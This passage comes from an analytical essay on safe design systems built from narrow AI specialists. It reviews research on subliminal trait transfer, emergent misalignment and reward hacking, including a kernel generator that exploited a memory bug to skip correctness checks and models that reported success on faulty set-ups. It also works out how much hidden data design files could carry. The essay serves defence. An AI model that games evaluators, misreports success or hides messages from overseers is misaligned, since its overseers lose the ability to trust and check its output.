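d · s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. For example, suppose there are two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1). Then Jd = 1 and s = η(1, 2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the student still moves towards the teacher overall.

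The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student ends up with the trait. If the trait makes no difference to the outputs used in training, Jd is zero and nothing transfers to the student. The theorem also covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. Li and colleagues find that the algebra no longer holds over many steps, although part of the pull towards the teacher remains.

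In a test with handwritten digits, a student network learned a skill from data with no visible connection to it. The teacher network learned to recognise digits and also had extra outputs that nobody trained. The student learned to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise digits far better than chance, without having seen a digit or a label. Li and colleagues found that this worked only when both networks had started from the same weights.

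The theorem is very relevant to secondary distillation. Operators who have saved the distilled learner could naturally train one copy to become a specialist and then train another copy to imitate that specialist. The teacher and student would then have the same starting point, which makes hidden traits easiest to pass on. The theorem doesn't apply to intelligence distillation, in which an AI system writes a new program.

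### What happens inside the student

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. They found that telling a teacher to love cats has almost the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activity. The student learns a similar vector. Resetting the student's activity along this direction to its original level removed more than half of the trait. When they removed the vector from the teacher before it generated the data, almost nothing passed to the student.

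This also helps explain why some traits don't pass from teacher to student. A steering vector could not make four of the 16 animals the model's favourite, and students didn't pick up a preference for those four from numbers either.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, followed the process during training. For each answer r to a prompt p, they calculated

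G = log P(r | biased instructions, p) − average log P(r | neutral instructions, p)

A positive G means that a biased teacher is more likely than a neutral one to give that answer. Individual answers can have a negative G, but the average over a biased teacher's answers can't be negative. An answer's G only weakly predicted the effect of training on it once, with correlations of about 0.05 to 0.27. When Liu and colleagues trained students for 200 steps on groups of answers with similar G, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. So the trait builds up from many small effects, and an inspector looking for one suspicious example may find nothing.

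They also tested a defence that penalises the student for drifting too far along a known trait direction. In a Qwen model, harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, with little loss on the number task. But the operators have to know which trait to watch for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes the same weakness in other defences and proposes a way to discover traits that nobody has named in advance.

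### Why compression may preserve a trait

Drexler's argument suggests that a tighter limit on what a student can learn should remove irrelevant traits. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and found the opposite. They limited how much training could change the student, mainly with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and learn a small correction to them. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights changes about 16.8 million numbers, but the smallest adapter, of rank 1, trains only 8,192 numbers.

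After full training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained on the same lists with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time. In larger adapters, penalties that keep the weight changes small also strengthened this transfer. With 500,000 lists, even full training passed the preference on strongly, which contradicts Blank and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the transfer needs low-rank training.

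This is probably because a student with plenty of capacity can memorise individual lists, while one with little capacity has to find a single, simple change that makes all the lists more likely. Adopting the teacher's love of cats is such a change.

This result is a serious problem for the idea that compression removes whatever a task doesn't need. The trait was a compact way to reproduce the training data, so pressure for simplicity favored keeping it. However, the experiment limited the size of the change to a large pretrained model, not the total size of the system. A model that starts with almost no knowledge has no existing concept of cats that a few numbers could activate, so it would need many more bits to represent the same preference. Feng and colleagues also suspect that complicated traits need more capacity, though their evidence is preliminary.

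The result applies most directly to secondary distillation. If a specialist's unwanted trait affects many of its answers, learning the trait may be an easy way for a smaller student to imitate them. Scoring the student on solving new engineering problems should be safer than scoring it on how closely it copies the specialist, because copying rewards it for reproducing the specialist's quirks. Nobody has compared how the two scoring methods affect the transfer of hidden traits.

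### Using a different base model

Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally didn't pass between different base models. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected GPT-4.1 nano students but not Qwen students. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers attributed this to the two models probably sharing an origin.

Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using only the teacher's lists that looked most likely to influence each student. The table gives the share of answers that showed the trait.

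| Student | Owl preference, same-model teacher | Owl preference, other teachers | Harmful answers, same-model teacher | Harmful answers, other teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0–2.1% | 45.2% | 0–0.4% |
| Llama | 6.8% | 0.8–1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Gemma | 29.3% | 1.5–2.1% | 8.2% | 0.2–0.4% |

Before training, the Qwen and Llama models chose owls about 1% of the time, so teachers from other families had little effect. The Llama student gave almost no harmful answers even with a Llama teacher, so its row is weak evidence for or against the defence.

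Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the protection is incomplete. They used small Pythia models, whose training is documented well enough that they could vary one thing at a time. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What the Pythia teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
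|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The typical effect is tiny when neither is shared, but in one run the preference rose by 61 points. The strongest effects between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so a careful developer might not see effects that strong.

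These students learned from the teacher's number lists. Using a different base model protected students much less when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as in standard knowledge distillation. The preference then passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in 13 pairs the teacher had more influence than one built from the student's own base model. Full probabilities include the teacher's probability for "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. After Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and it almost vanished between two Pythia models of different sizes.

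An engineering specialist whose output vocabulary contains only symbols for shapes, materials and loads can't learn a teacher model's probabilities for political or personal words. It could still learn a preference expressed in technical terms, such as a habit of choosing one material without good reason.

Tang and colleagues also report encouraging results for students with little prior training. Pythia models taken from step 2,000 of their original 143,000 training steps picked up almost none of the preference from fully trained teachers. Models from later stages did pick it up, and the ability to do so appeared between steps 2,000 and 4,000. A distilled learner might pick up little at first for the same reason. But it would be a much stronger learner than an early Pythia model, and any such protection might disappear as its training progressed.

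### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Unwanted behaviour can also appear without a biased teacher. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the model also began to express a desire to harm people and take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code, which is called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course, so the apparent purpose of the training examples mattered more than the code itself.

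Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 test prompts instead of the original eight questions. Those eight had been chosen for their interesting answers and drew misaligned responses about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected. This trend is worrying for a proposal that depends on very capable systems, though size is only a rough guide to how well a compact learner can learn.

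Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could stop training before misalignment became statistically significant and keep at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, they could keep 75% and 87%. They could stop at the right point because they knew what to test for and had a control model trained on secure code.

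*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives evidence about the cause. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training all used the same small set of directions in the model's activity, which existed before the training. Blocking these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a related explanation, in which insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards such characters from its earlier training text.

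If this is right, a learner that starts with almost no knowledge should be less vulnerable, because its training data wouldn't include descriptions of villains. This may be the best safety argument for starting with such a learner, as Drexler proposes, rather than narrowing a general model, but nobody has tested it. An engineering curriculum could still encourage unwanted behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit their scoring systems, even though the training material contained nothing harmful. A specialist trained against a faulty simulator could learn to exploit the faults.

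### Choices for the builder

The table sets out the main precautions and how far researchers have tested them.

| Precaution | Evidence so far | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the teacher's outputs | Traits pass through strict filters | Filters for engineering files |
| Use a teacher with a different base model | Works well for number lists, poorly for full probabilities | Complicated aims |
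| Start a fresh student from random weights | Blocks transfer in small digit networks | Traits in full-size language models |
| Audit the teacher first | A teacher's visible preference only partly predicts what it passes on | Whether audits find aims that nobody has named |
| Leave irrelevant words out of the probabilities | Greatly reduces transfer in small models | Preferences expressed in technical terms |
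| Penalise drift towards a known trait | Greatly reduces harmful answers in one model | Unknown traits |
| Stop training early | Usually prevents emergent misalignment at a modest cost | Specialists taught from a nearly empty learner |
| Present faulty examples as faults | Largely prevents emergent misalignment from insecure code | Engineering lessons |

In secondary distillation, the compute saved by reusing the specialist's starting weights would not be worth having the teacher and student share a starting point. Where possible, operators should also score the student on how well it solves problems instead of how closely it matches the specialist's probabilities.

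Developers can look for traits that survived distillation by training a second student on data from a clean version of the teacher and comparing the two students. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' work, recommends checking where models and training data came from as well as how a model behaves. The wording of a test can also affect its result. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to everyday questions.

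Operators could also use Feng and colleagues' result to make any hidden trait easier to see. Before training the real student, they could train a disposable one on the same data, using the teacher's base model and a very small adapter. This is untested, and operators would still have to ask about the right trait.

A specialist that outputs only geometry files can't answer questions about its preferences, so operators would have to infer its objective from its designs. For example, a heat-shield specialist trained on simulations with a temperature sensor at the nose may have learned to keep the whole shield cool, or only the sensor. If operators move the sensor and the cooling moves with it, the specialist probably learned to cool the sensor, which is the equivalent of the green arrow in Hubinger's example.

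## Joining specialists into an engineering design system

A specialist that only reads and writes geometry files can't ask a customer what a part is for, and a heat-shield specialist can't design the aircraft around its shield. In the appendix to his 2015 report, Drexler describes a system of specialists that discusses requirements with users, generates and tests designs, explains the results and stores useful discoveries. He bases its structure on engineering organisations, which divide a large job into subsystems and then into specialties such as optics, structures and electronics.

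### The modules

The system has an outer part that deals with people (the top three rows of the table) and an inner part that does the engineering. Drexler explains what most of the modules do but doesn't list what to withhold from each, so the last column follows from his general aims.

| Module | Job | Must know | Can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch interface | Discusses the job in words and drawings | The user's language, engineering terms | Advanced design methods |
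| Specification generator | Turns tables and labelled drawings into a formal physical description | Units, physical quantities, what a complete specification contains | Who the user is |
| Specification explainer | Turns physical descriptions back into tables and drawings | The same formats | Who the user is |
| Design generators | Propose designs | The physics and methods of one field | Human language, the customer, other jobs |
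| Design searcher | Finds earlier designs that suit the job | How to compare specifications | Who ordered the earlier designs |
| Design evaluators | Test and score designs | Physical limits and performance criteria | The generator's reasons |
| Simulation server | Calculates temperatures, stresses or airflow | Equations and material data | What the part is for |
| Curator | Decides which designs to keep | Measures of novelty and performance | Human language, the customer |
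| Catalogue | Stores designs | Nothing, since it is a database | Everything else |

The simulation server can be ordinary physics software. Drexler's diagram includes a design searcher but doesn't describe it. Presumably it finds the earlier solutions that he says generators can draw on.

According to Drexler, the outer modules, including the one with the most knowledge of people, play no part in the engineering itself. No module therefore needs both superhuman engineering ability and knowledge of people. In a 2018 talk, he used translation as an example of broad knowledge without agency. A translation system might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human motives, but it would still only turn one string of text into another.

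The chat interface fits that example less well because it converses with the user and can influence their requests. A sensible precaution is to have a simple display program show the user the final specification, so that they approve the actual numbers rather than the interface's description of them.

### A heat sink from request to design

*A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partly automated system that turned a plain-language request for a heat sink into an optimised design. A hypothetical job of the same kind shows how Drexler's modules would divide the work.

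A user needs a heat sink for a power module, a package of electronic switches that controls the current in a motor. The module gives off 250 watts of heat. The air around it can reach 40°C, and its base must stay below 90°C. The thermal resistance, or temperature rise per watt, can therefore be at most

R = (90 − 40) / 250 = 0.2°C per watt

The job then runs as follows:

1. The user describes the job and draws a sketch, which the chat interface turns into a labelled drawing and a table of requirements.
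2. The specification generator converts these into 60 numbers, such as heat output, air temperature and maximum width. It finds that the user wants a heat sink 120 mm wide for a module 140 mm wide, and flags the conflict. The explainer reports this through the chat interface, and the user raises the limit to 160 mm.
3. The searcher finds five earlier designs with similar specifications.
4. A generator proposes a heat sink with 400 fins, using 10 numbers to describe each fin.
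5. The evaluators check size and weight, obtain temperatures at 10,000 points from the simulation server, and return 20 scores.
6. The generator revises the design and the evaluators score it again, until they have tested 200 candidates. The best one keeps the base at 84°C.
7. The explainer and chat interface present that design to the user, and the curator stores a compact version.

With 16 bits for each number, the messages have these sizes:

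| Message | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| User to chat interface | Conversation and sketch | about 200 kB |
| Chat interface to specification generator | Labelled drawing and table | about 5 kB |
| Specification generator to explainer | One of four status codes for each requirement | 120 bits |
| Specification generator to inner modules | 60 values | 960 bits (120 bytes) |
| Searcher to generator | Five compact designs of 40 values each | 400 bytes |
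| Generator to evaluators | 4,000 values | 8 kB |
| Evaluators to simulation server | Design and specification | about 8 kB |
| Simulation server to evaluators | 10,000 temperatures | 20 kB |
| Evaluators to generator | 20 scores | 320 bits (40 bytes) |
| Evaluators to explainer | Best design and its scores | about 8 kB |
| Curator to catalogue | 40 values | 80 bytes |

### What narrow formats let through

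In a domain-specific interface, each message has fixed fields, and a simple program can reject any message that doesn't fit them. The generator never receives the customer's name or the conversation. It can't send the evaluators an argument for a high score or make the simulation server run another program.

Numbers can still carry coded text. At one byte per letter, the 120-byte specification has room for about 20 English words, and an 8 kB design has room for about 1,300. A real design needs most of its numbers to describe the part, but there are several places to hide a message without making the heat sink worse:

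- **Excess precision.** A 16-bit number divides 60 mm into steps of about 0.001 mm. If the workshop can only work to 0.1 mm, 600 different values are enough, and those need log₂ 600 ≈ 9.2 bits. The remaining 6.8 bits in each of 4,000 numbers add up to 3.4 kB.
- **Order.** If the file can list the 400 fins in any order, the order alone can carry log₂(400!) ≈ 2,900 bits, or about 360 bytes.
- **Choice of design.** A generator that can choose among 1,000 equally good designs can send about 10 bits with each choice. Over 200 candidates, that comes to 250 bytes.

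A program placed between the modules can round every number and sort the fins, but it can't stop the generator from choosing among good designs.

A hidden message also has no effect unless something can decode it. A simulation server that solves fixed equations would not, but another specialist taught from a copy of the same distilled learner might, as might a later copy of the generator that retrieves the design from the catalogue. Using ordinary software for as many modules as possible may therefore help more than shortening each message by a few bits.

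The specifications carry information in the other direction, from the world to the specialists. One heat-sink job reveals very little, but a thousand jobs contain 120 kB of specifications, from which a strong learner could infer the common voltages, air temperatures and vibration levels, and perhaps what kinds of machine its customers build. Drexler recognises that jobs can carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world, and uses checkpoint/restart to stop it from accumulating.

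### Resetting the specialists and keeping a catalogue

Let xₜ be job number t, yₜ the resulting design, and sₜ the state of the specialist when the job begins. A specialist that keeps learning follows two rules:

yₜ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, xₜ)

The second rule carries information from each job into the next. Checkpoint/restart removes it and starts every job from the same saved state s₀:

yₜ = f(s₀, xₜ)

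The thousandth customer gets exactly the same specialist as the first. Drexler adds that this makes the system's behaviour consistent and easier to debug, so engineers might want it even if they weren't worried about safety.

The drawback is that the specialist has to rediscover a good fin pattern every time. The catalogue restores some of the lost learning:

yₜ = f(s₀, xₜ, Cₜ)

Here Cₜ is the catalogue's contents at the start of the job. The system now learns by adding entries to a database, and operators can read, edit and delete those entries. Drexler compares them to provisional if-then rules of the form "if a job looks like this, start from that design." He would store each entry in a canonical form, a single standard description with adjustable numbers. That makes entries shorter, easier to search and useful for more jobs. In the heat-sink example, 40 numbers can replace 4,000 because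 most of the fins repeat a few shapes.

But the catalogue also reopens a path from one job to the next. Drexler requires only that stored designs are novel and perform well. Operators could add stricter rules:

- Store only designs that passed evaluation by a module other than the generator.
- Have a simple program round and sort each design before storage.
- Allow no comments, names or other free text.
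- Limit how much each job can add. At 80 bytes a job, 1,000 jobs add 80 kB, whereas storing every candidate in full would add 1.6 GB.
- Record which job produced each entry and which earlier entries it drew on, so that operators can delete a bad entry and its descendants.
- Don't train specialists on the catalogue without a new audit.

The rule about training exists because student models in the subliminal-learning experiments picked up hidden traits by training on numbers a teacher model had generated. A frozen specialist that looks up a design doesn't change its weights, so it can't acquire a trait that way.

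Operators also have to decide how long a job lasts, because a specialist can accumulate a lot of information before its next reset. They could restart the generator before it generates each candidate and give it only the specification, some earlier designs and their scores.

### AlphaEvolve: a general model with outside scoring

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving computer programs, already works much like this. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

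1. Select some earlier programs from a database and put them in a prompt with their scores.
2. Ask a Gemini language model to propose an edit.
3. Run the edited program through an evaluation program supplied by the user.
4. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

Each proposal comes from a separate call to a language model, so most of the progress accumulates in the database. When Novikov and colleagues removed the database and gave the model the original program every time, it did clearly worse on both problems they tested.

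The system found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also sped up an important piece of software for training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Its first contribution to TPUs, Google's AI chips, was modest. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit, a problem that other design software caught independently. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to optimise its next generation of TPUs and had built one of its unusual circuit designs into the chips.

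AlphaEvolve follows Drexler's template most closely in its scoring. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), customers of the commercial version can run the evaluation program on their own computers and send back only the scores. This lets them keep test data private.

The generator departs from the template because it is a general model with broad knowledge of the world. Users also describe the problem to it in ordinary language and can add research papers. It outputs programs, a much less restrictive format than a geometry file because programs can take actions when run. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* says candidates run in an isolated test environment and descriptive "insights" are stored in the database with the scores. AlphaEvolve can also store instructions that the language model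 writes for later prompts. A strict catalogue would exclude both the insights and the instructions, but the instructions improved results in Novikov and colleagues' tests.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, shows some of what a narrower generator can do. It used small models trained only on code, and larger models didn't improve its results. But it changed only 10 to 20 lines at a time and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs thousands of proposals. The two systems differ in too many ways to tell how much of this gap is due to the broader knowledge of AlphaEvolve's models. When Novikov and colleagues restricted AlphaEvolve to a single small model, its matrix-multiplication results got worse, which suggests a builder would lose some performance by using a weaker generator.

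### AlphaChip: a specialist with disputed gains

AlphaChip is much closer to Drexler's idea of a specialist. It decides where to put the large blocks on a chip, such as memories, and trains only on chip layouts. It places one block at a time on a grid and receives a score at the end. With the settings that critics used in their tests, the cost it tries to minimise is

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

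Each term is a quick estimate on a standard scale. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced AlphaChip, reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, write that Google used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU.

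Other researchers dispute the size of the gains. In an early test, older methods did better, but Goldie and colleagues objected that the testers had skipped AlphaChip's pre-training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. For one processor design, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) addressed much of this criticism in their updated study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They started from Google's released pre-trained model, used about ten times as many data-collection processes as before and did twice the recommended amount of training. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and keeps them more selectively as the search proceeds.

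| Comparison on nine test cases | AlphaChip better | Simulated annealing better |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | 3 | 6 |
| Final wire length | 2 | 7 |
| Signal timing | 6 | 3 |

On one large processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours and simulated annealing about 900. The human layout of that processor had the worst estimated cost but the best timing of the six methods, so estimated cost was a poor guide to timing there. Human experts beat AlphaChip overall in five of six cases involving large designs.

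Google's use of the layouts is strong evidence that AlphaChip works well enough for commercial chips. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, because Google's chip data are private. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat two commercial tools in a 2020 blind comparison, by 13 to 4 and 15 to 1, excluding ties, but licence terms prevent them from publishing the details. Simpler methods did better on most measures in the public tests.

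If simulated annealing performed as well as a learned system, a builder who cares about safety would have a good reason to choose it, because it has no learned knowledge to audit and no weights that could contain a hidden trait. Before training a superhuman specialist, a builder should check whether an ordinary search program can do the job.

### Redesigning a stent

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) give the best recent mechanical example in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts with more than a thousand CAD parameters*. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, to improve a stent, a small metal tube that holds a blood vessel open. The model wrote design files that could set about 1,650 values. A separate pipeline built each design, simulated its expansion and scored the strain in the bends where the metal is most likely to fail.

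The budget was 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. The model reduced the strain score by 32%, while Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser, reduced it by about 10% from the same starting point. The model calls cost $19. In a more detailed simulation that the model had never seen, one of its earlier designs had 63% less damage at the worst spot than the original, but needed about 16% more force to compress onto its balloon.

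Starostina and colleagues' results support Drexler's idea of a compact catalogue. The later designs each had 800 to 1,200 values, but most reused two or three shapes around the stent, so 27 to 40 values would be enough to describe one of these.

The system also follows the template by separating design from scoring and fixing the limits in advance. Unlike the template, it uses a general model, which could write and run its own programs to analyze the full simulation results. Three quarters of the improvement came from the first three designs, which the model proposed after seeing results only for the original stent. Starostina and colleagues conclude that the model's first idea came from prior knowledge. A specialist taught only mechanics and stent design might have had the same idea, but nobody has tested such a specialist.

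The project also shows how information can persist through a reset. In pilot sessions, the model asked for kinds of changes that the file format didn't allow, and the researchers extended the format. The main run started without the pilot conversations but kept the extended format, so the model still had access to part of what the researchers had learned from the pilots. A builder should therefore treat a specialist's request for a broader format as a change to the system's memory, and have a person review it.

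### Building a processor

Design Conductor (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) departs much further from the template. Given a 219-word specification for a simple processor, it produced several complete layouts in 12 hours. These could run at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz target, with roughly the performance of a 2011 laptop chip.

The system's general language models can run commands, edit files and start other agents. The system manages its own memory, which lasts indefinitely, but each customer's design gets a separate copy of the system and no information passes between copies. The system writes many of its own tests, but it compares the processor's behaviour with an independent simulator.

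| | Generator | Scoring | What it sends | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's template | Narrow specialists | Separate evaluators | Technical data in fixed formats | Approved catalogue entries |
| AlphaEvolve | General models | User's program | Edits to code | Database of programs, scores and some text |
| AlphaChip | Chip-layout specialist | Fixed cost formula | Positions on a grid | Trained weights |
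| Stent system | General model | Fixed simulation pipeline | Design files, with written reasons | The extended file format |
| Design Conductor | General models | Independent simulator and chip software, partly through its own tests | Files, commands and text | Its own notes, for one customer |

The systems with general models can do more varied work than AlphaChip, but they solve different problems from it, so the table can't show how much Drexler's restrictions would reduce performance. Researchers could measure that by giving the same job to two versions of one system, one with free text and lasting memory and one without either.

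### How finely to divide the work

Smaller modules need less knowledge but more connections. If any of 30 specialists can exchange data with any other, there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible connections to audit. If they form a hierarchy in which each module except the top one connects to a single module above it, there are only 29.

Splitting a problem in the wrong place can also make the design worse. Taller fins on a heat sink give off more heat, but they add weight and slow the air, so one module can't choose their height independently of another that handles airflow. The stent needed coordinated changes to its overall proportions, which a separate specialist for each ring might have missed. The hypersonic aircraft specialist in Drexler's example handles structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems together.

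It makes sense to divide the work where the modules need to exchange only a few numbers. If two modules must exchange complete designs hundreds of times, they might as well be one specialist, as long as the combined curriculum is still narrow.

### Who writes the specification and divides the task

Drexler treats dividing a task into smaller ones as its own specialty. Current systems usually give this job to a general model with some human supervision. The agent in Mohammed (2025), *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, splits a processor into components, and engineers guide it, especially during debugging. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person sets goals and approves the work, while a coordinating model writes tasks for other models. Each task lists the proposed change, the files involved, the tests to pass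 and the computing power available, most of which would fit a fixed format.

The module that divides tasks needs more context than the specialists, and its work is the closest to the strategic planning that worries Drexler. For a standard product such as a heat sink, engineers can divide the task once and reuse the plan for every job. For a new product, a module could propose a plan for a person to approve before any specialist starts.

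The specification will probably need more human attention than Drexler's diagram suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what to ask for, because important constraints became clear only after they saw results. Krishna and colleagues' specification limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction; without that limit, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor. Starostina and colleagues had a person set up the stent simulations because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. A specification generator would have to detect missing requirements as well as conflicting ones.

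### Where to allow language, and what to log

In a strict version of Drexler's system, only the chat interface would read free text. Labels on the user's drawing would come from a fixed list, because a free-text label could carry instructions into the specification generator.

*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) shows that evaluators can give useful structured feedback. Its simulation software reports failures by type, such as too much stress or too little clearance. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) divides mechanical design among four agents, which can read the physics test results but can't change them. Written explanations still help human reviewers. The model that redesigned the stent gave reasons and predictions with each proposal, and a builder could log such text without sending it to any other module.

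The logs for the heat-sink job would be small. Two hundred designs take 1.6 MB and their simulated temperatures take 4 MB, so a thousand jobs would need about 6 GB. Operators should record every message between modules, including rejected ones, every addition to the catalogue, and every change to a format or evaluator. Nobody could read all the logs, but software could search them for unusual patterns, such as digits that vary a lot without affecting performance.

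Checkpoint/restart makes the logs more useful. If a specialist always starts from the same state, operators can rerun an old job with the same inputs and random numbers and check that they get the same design. A difference would mean something had changed or the log was incomplete. But to get identical results from simulated annealing on different processors, Cheng and colleagues had to replace one calculation with a lookup table and package the program with its software environment. A large neural network's results would probably be harder to repeat exactly.

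## Checking the designs the system produces

A design system with no aims of its own can still deliver a dangerous design. In the heat-sink job, the specification gives the heat output and the air temperature but omits dust, so 400 closely spaced fins that cool well in clean air could clog in a sawmill. A specialist system that has never learned about sawmills can't anticipate the sawdust, though a human engineer might.

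The simulation could also be wrong. In the simulation, the winning design kept the base at 84°C, 44°C above the air. If the true rise is 14% larger, the base will exceed its 90°C limit. The search could also favor designs because of an error in the evaluator. If the simulation underestimates the temperature for designs with very thin fins, a search for low temperatures will produce very thin fins. Keeping the generator separate from the evaluator doesn't prevent this.

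### Why more search makes it worse

Suppose that candidate designs' scores follow a bell curve, except that 1 design in 10,000 exploits a simulator fault that adds eight standard deviations to its score.

| Candidates tested (invented fault rate) | Expected number that exploit the fault | Chance of at least one | Best sound design, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | 2% | 2.7 |
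| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 4.9 |

Searching 5,000 times as many candidates produces 5,000 times as many exploits, but the best sound design's score rises only from 2.7 to 4.9. The exploits score about 8, so in the largest search nearly all of them rank above every sound design. An engineer who inspected the top 50 designs would probably see only exploits.

Real searches are usually worse than this because they revise the candidates that scored well instead of picking candidates at random. One exploit found by chance can then be carried into hundreds of later designs.

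A second evaluator helps if its faults differ from the first's. If each has a fault that affects 1 design in 10,000, and the faults are independent, the expected number of designs that exploit both is 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. But if both programs use the same faulty table of material properties, perhaps a tenth of the 100 exploits would pass the second check, and those ten would still be at the top of the ranking. Drexler lists as an open question which of his own safeguards fail independently and which share a common cause of failure.

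Operators also have to keep the second evaluator out of the search. If the generator receives its scores, the search will find designs that exploit flaws in both evaluators. Operators who work down the ranking until a design passes are also searching against the second evaluator, but more slowly. When the second evaluator rejects the leading designs, operators should repair the first evaluator before running the search again.

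### Sakana's kernel generator

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The system translated code from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into Nvidia's CUDA language, then used evolutionary search to make it faster. Sakana claimed performance gains of 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It also released the kernels in a dataset that it described as "verified" in its technical paper (Lange, corresponding author).

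Outside users soon found problems. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code. He also said that Sakana should have stopped to investigate when its two benchmark runs gave wildly different results.

Within days, Sakana admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let the system skip the correctness check. It had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened the code that checks and times the kernels, and said it would revise the paper.

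*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark Sakana used, describes a memory exploit of this sort. The generated kernel does nothing, but it passes because the evaluation program reads its output from memory where the reference code has already left the correct answer. Since the kernel does no work, it is also extremely fast. Other generated programs contained a real kernel but never called it, or called an existing library routine instead.

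The lab also recommends checking whether a claimed speed makes sense. Suppose a kernel has to read 4 GB from memory that can deliver 2,000 GB a second. The kernel can't finish in less than 2 milliseconds, so if the evaluator reports 0.1 milliseconds, the evaluator is wrong. An engineer can make this check without understanding the kernel.

This case can be explained without assuming that the system wanted to deceive anyone. The evaluation rewarded fast programs that passed a faulty check, and the search found some. *Kevin* (2025) reports similar behaviour in a model trained specifically to write kernels, which sometimes copied the reference code until the researchers added strict rules against it. The model's share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82% after training. Rules against specific tricks work only once somebody has noticed those tricks, so they are a weak defence against a much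 more inventive generator.

The 2026 study *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a better safeguard in its analysis of thousands of attempts by three leading models to optimise kernels and algorithms. The agents could see only an easily computed stand-in for the real objective, while the researchers kept a separate set of real tasks hidden for scoring. If an agent's score improves on the visible tasks but not on the hidden ones, it has probably exploited the evaluation. A builder could likewise test designs against a hidden set of loads and temperatures.

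### From simulation to proof

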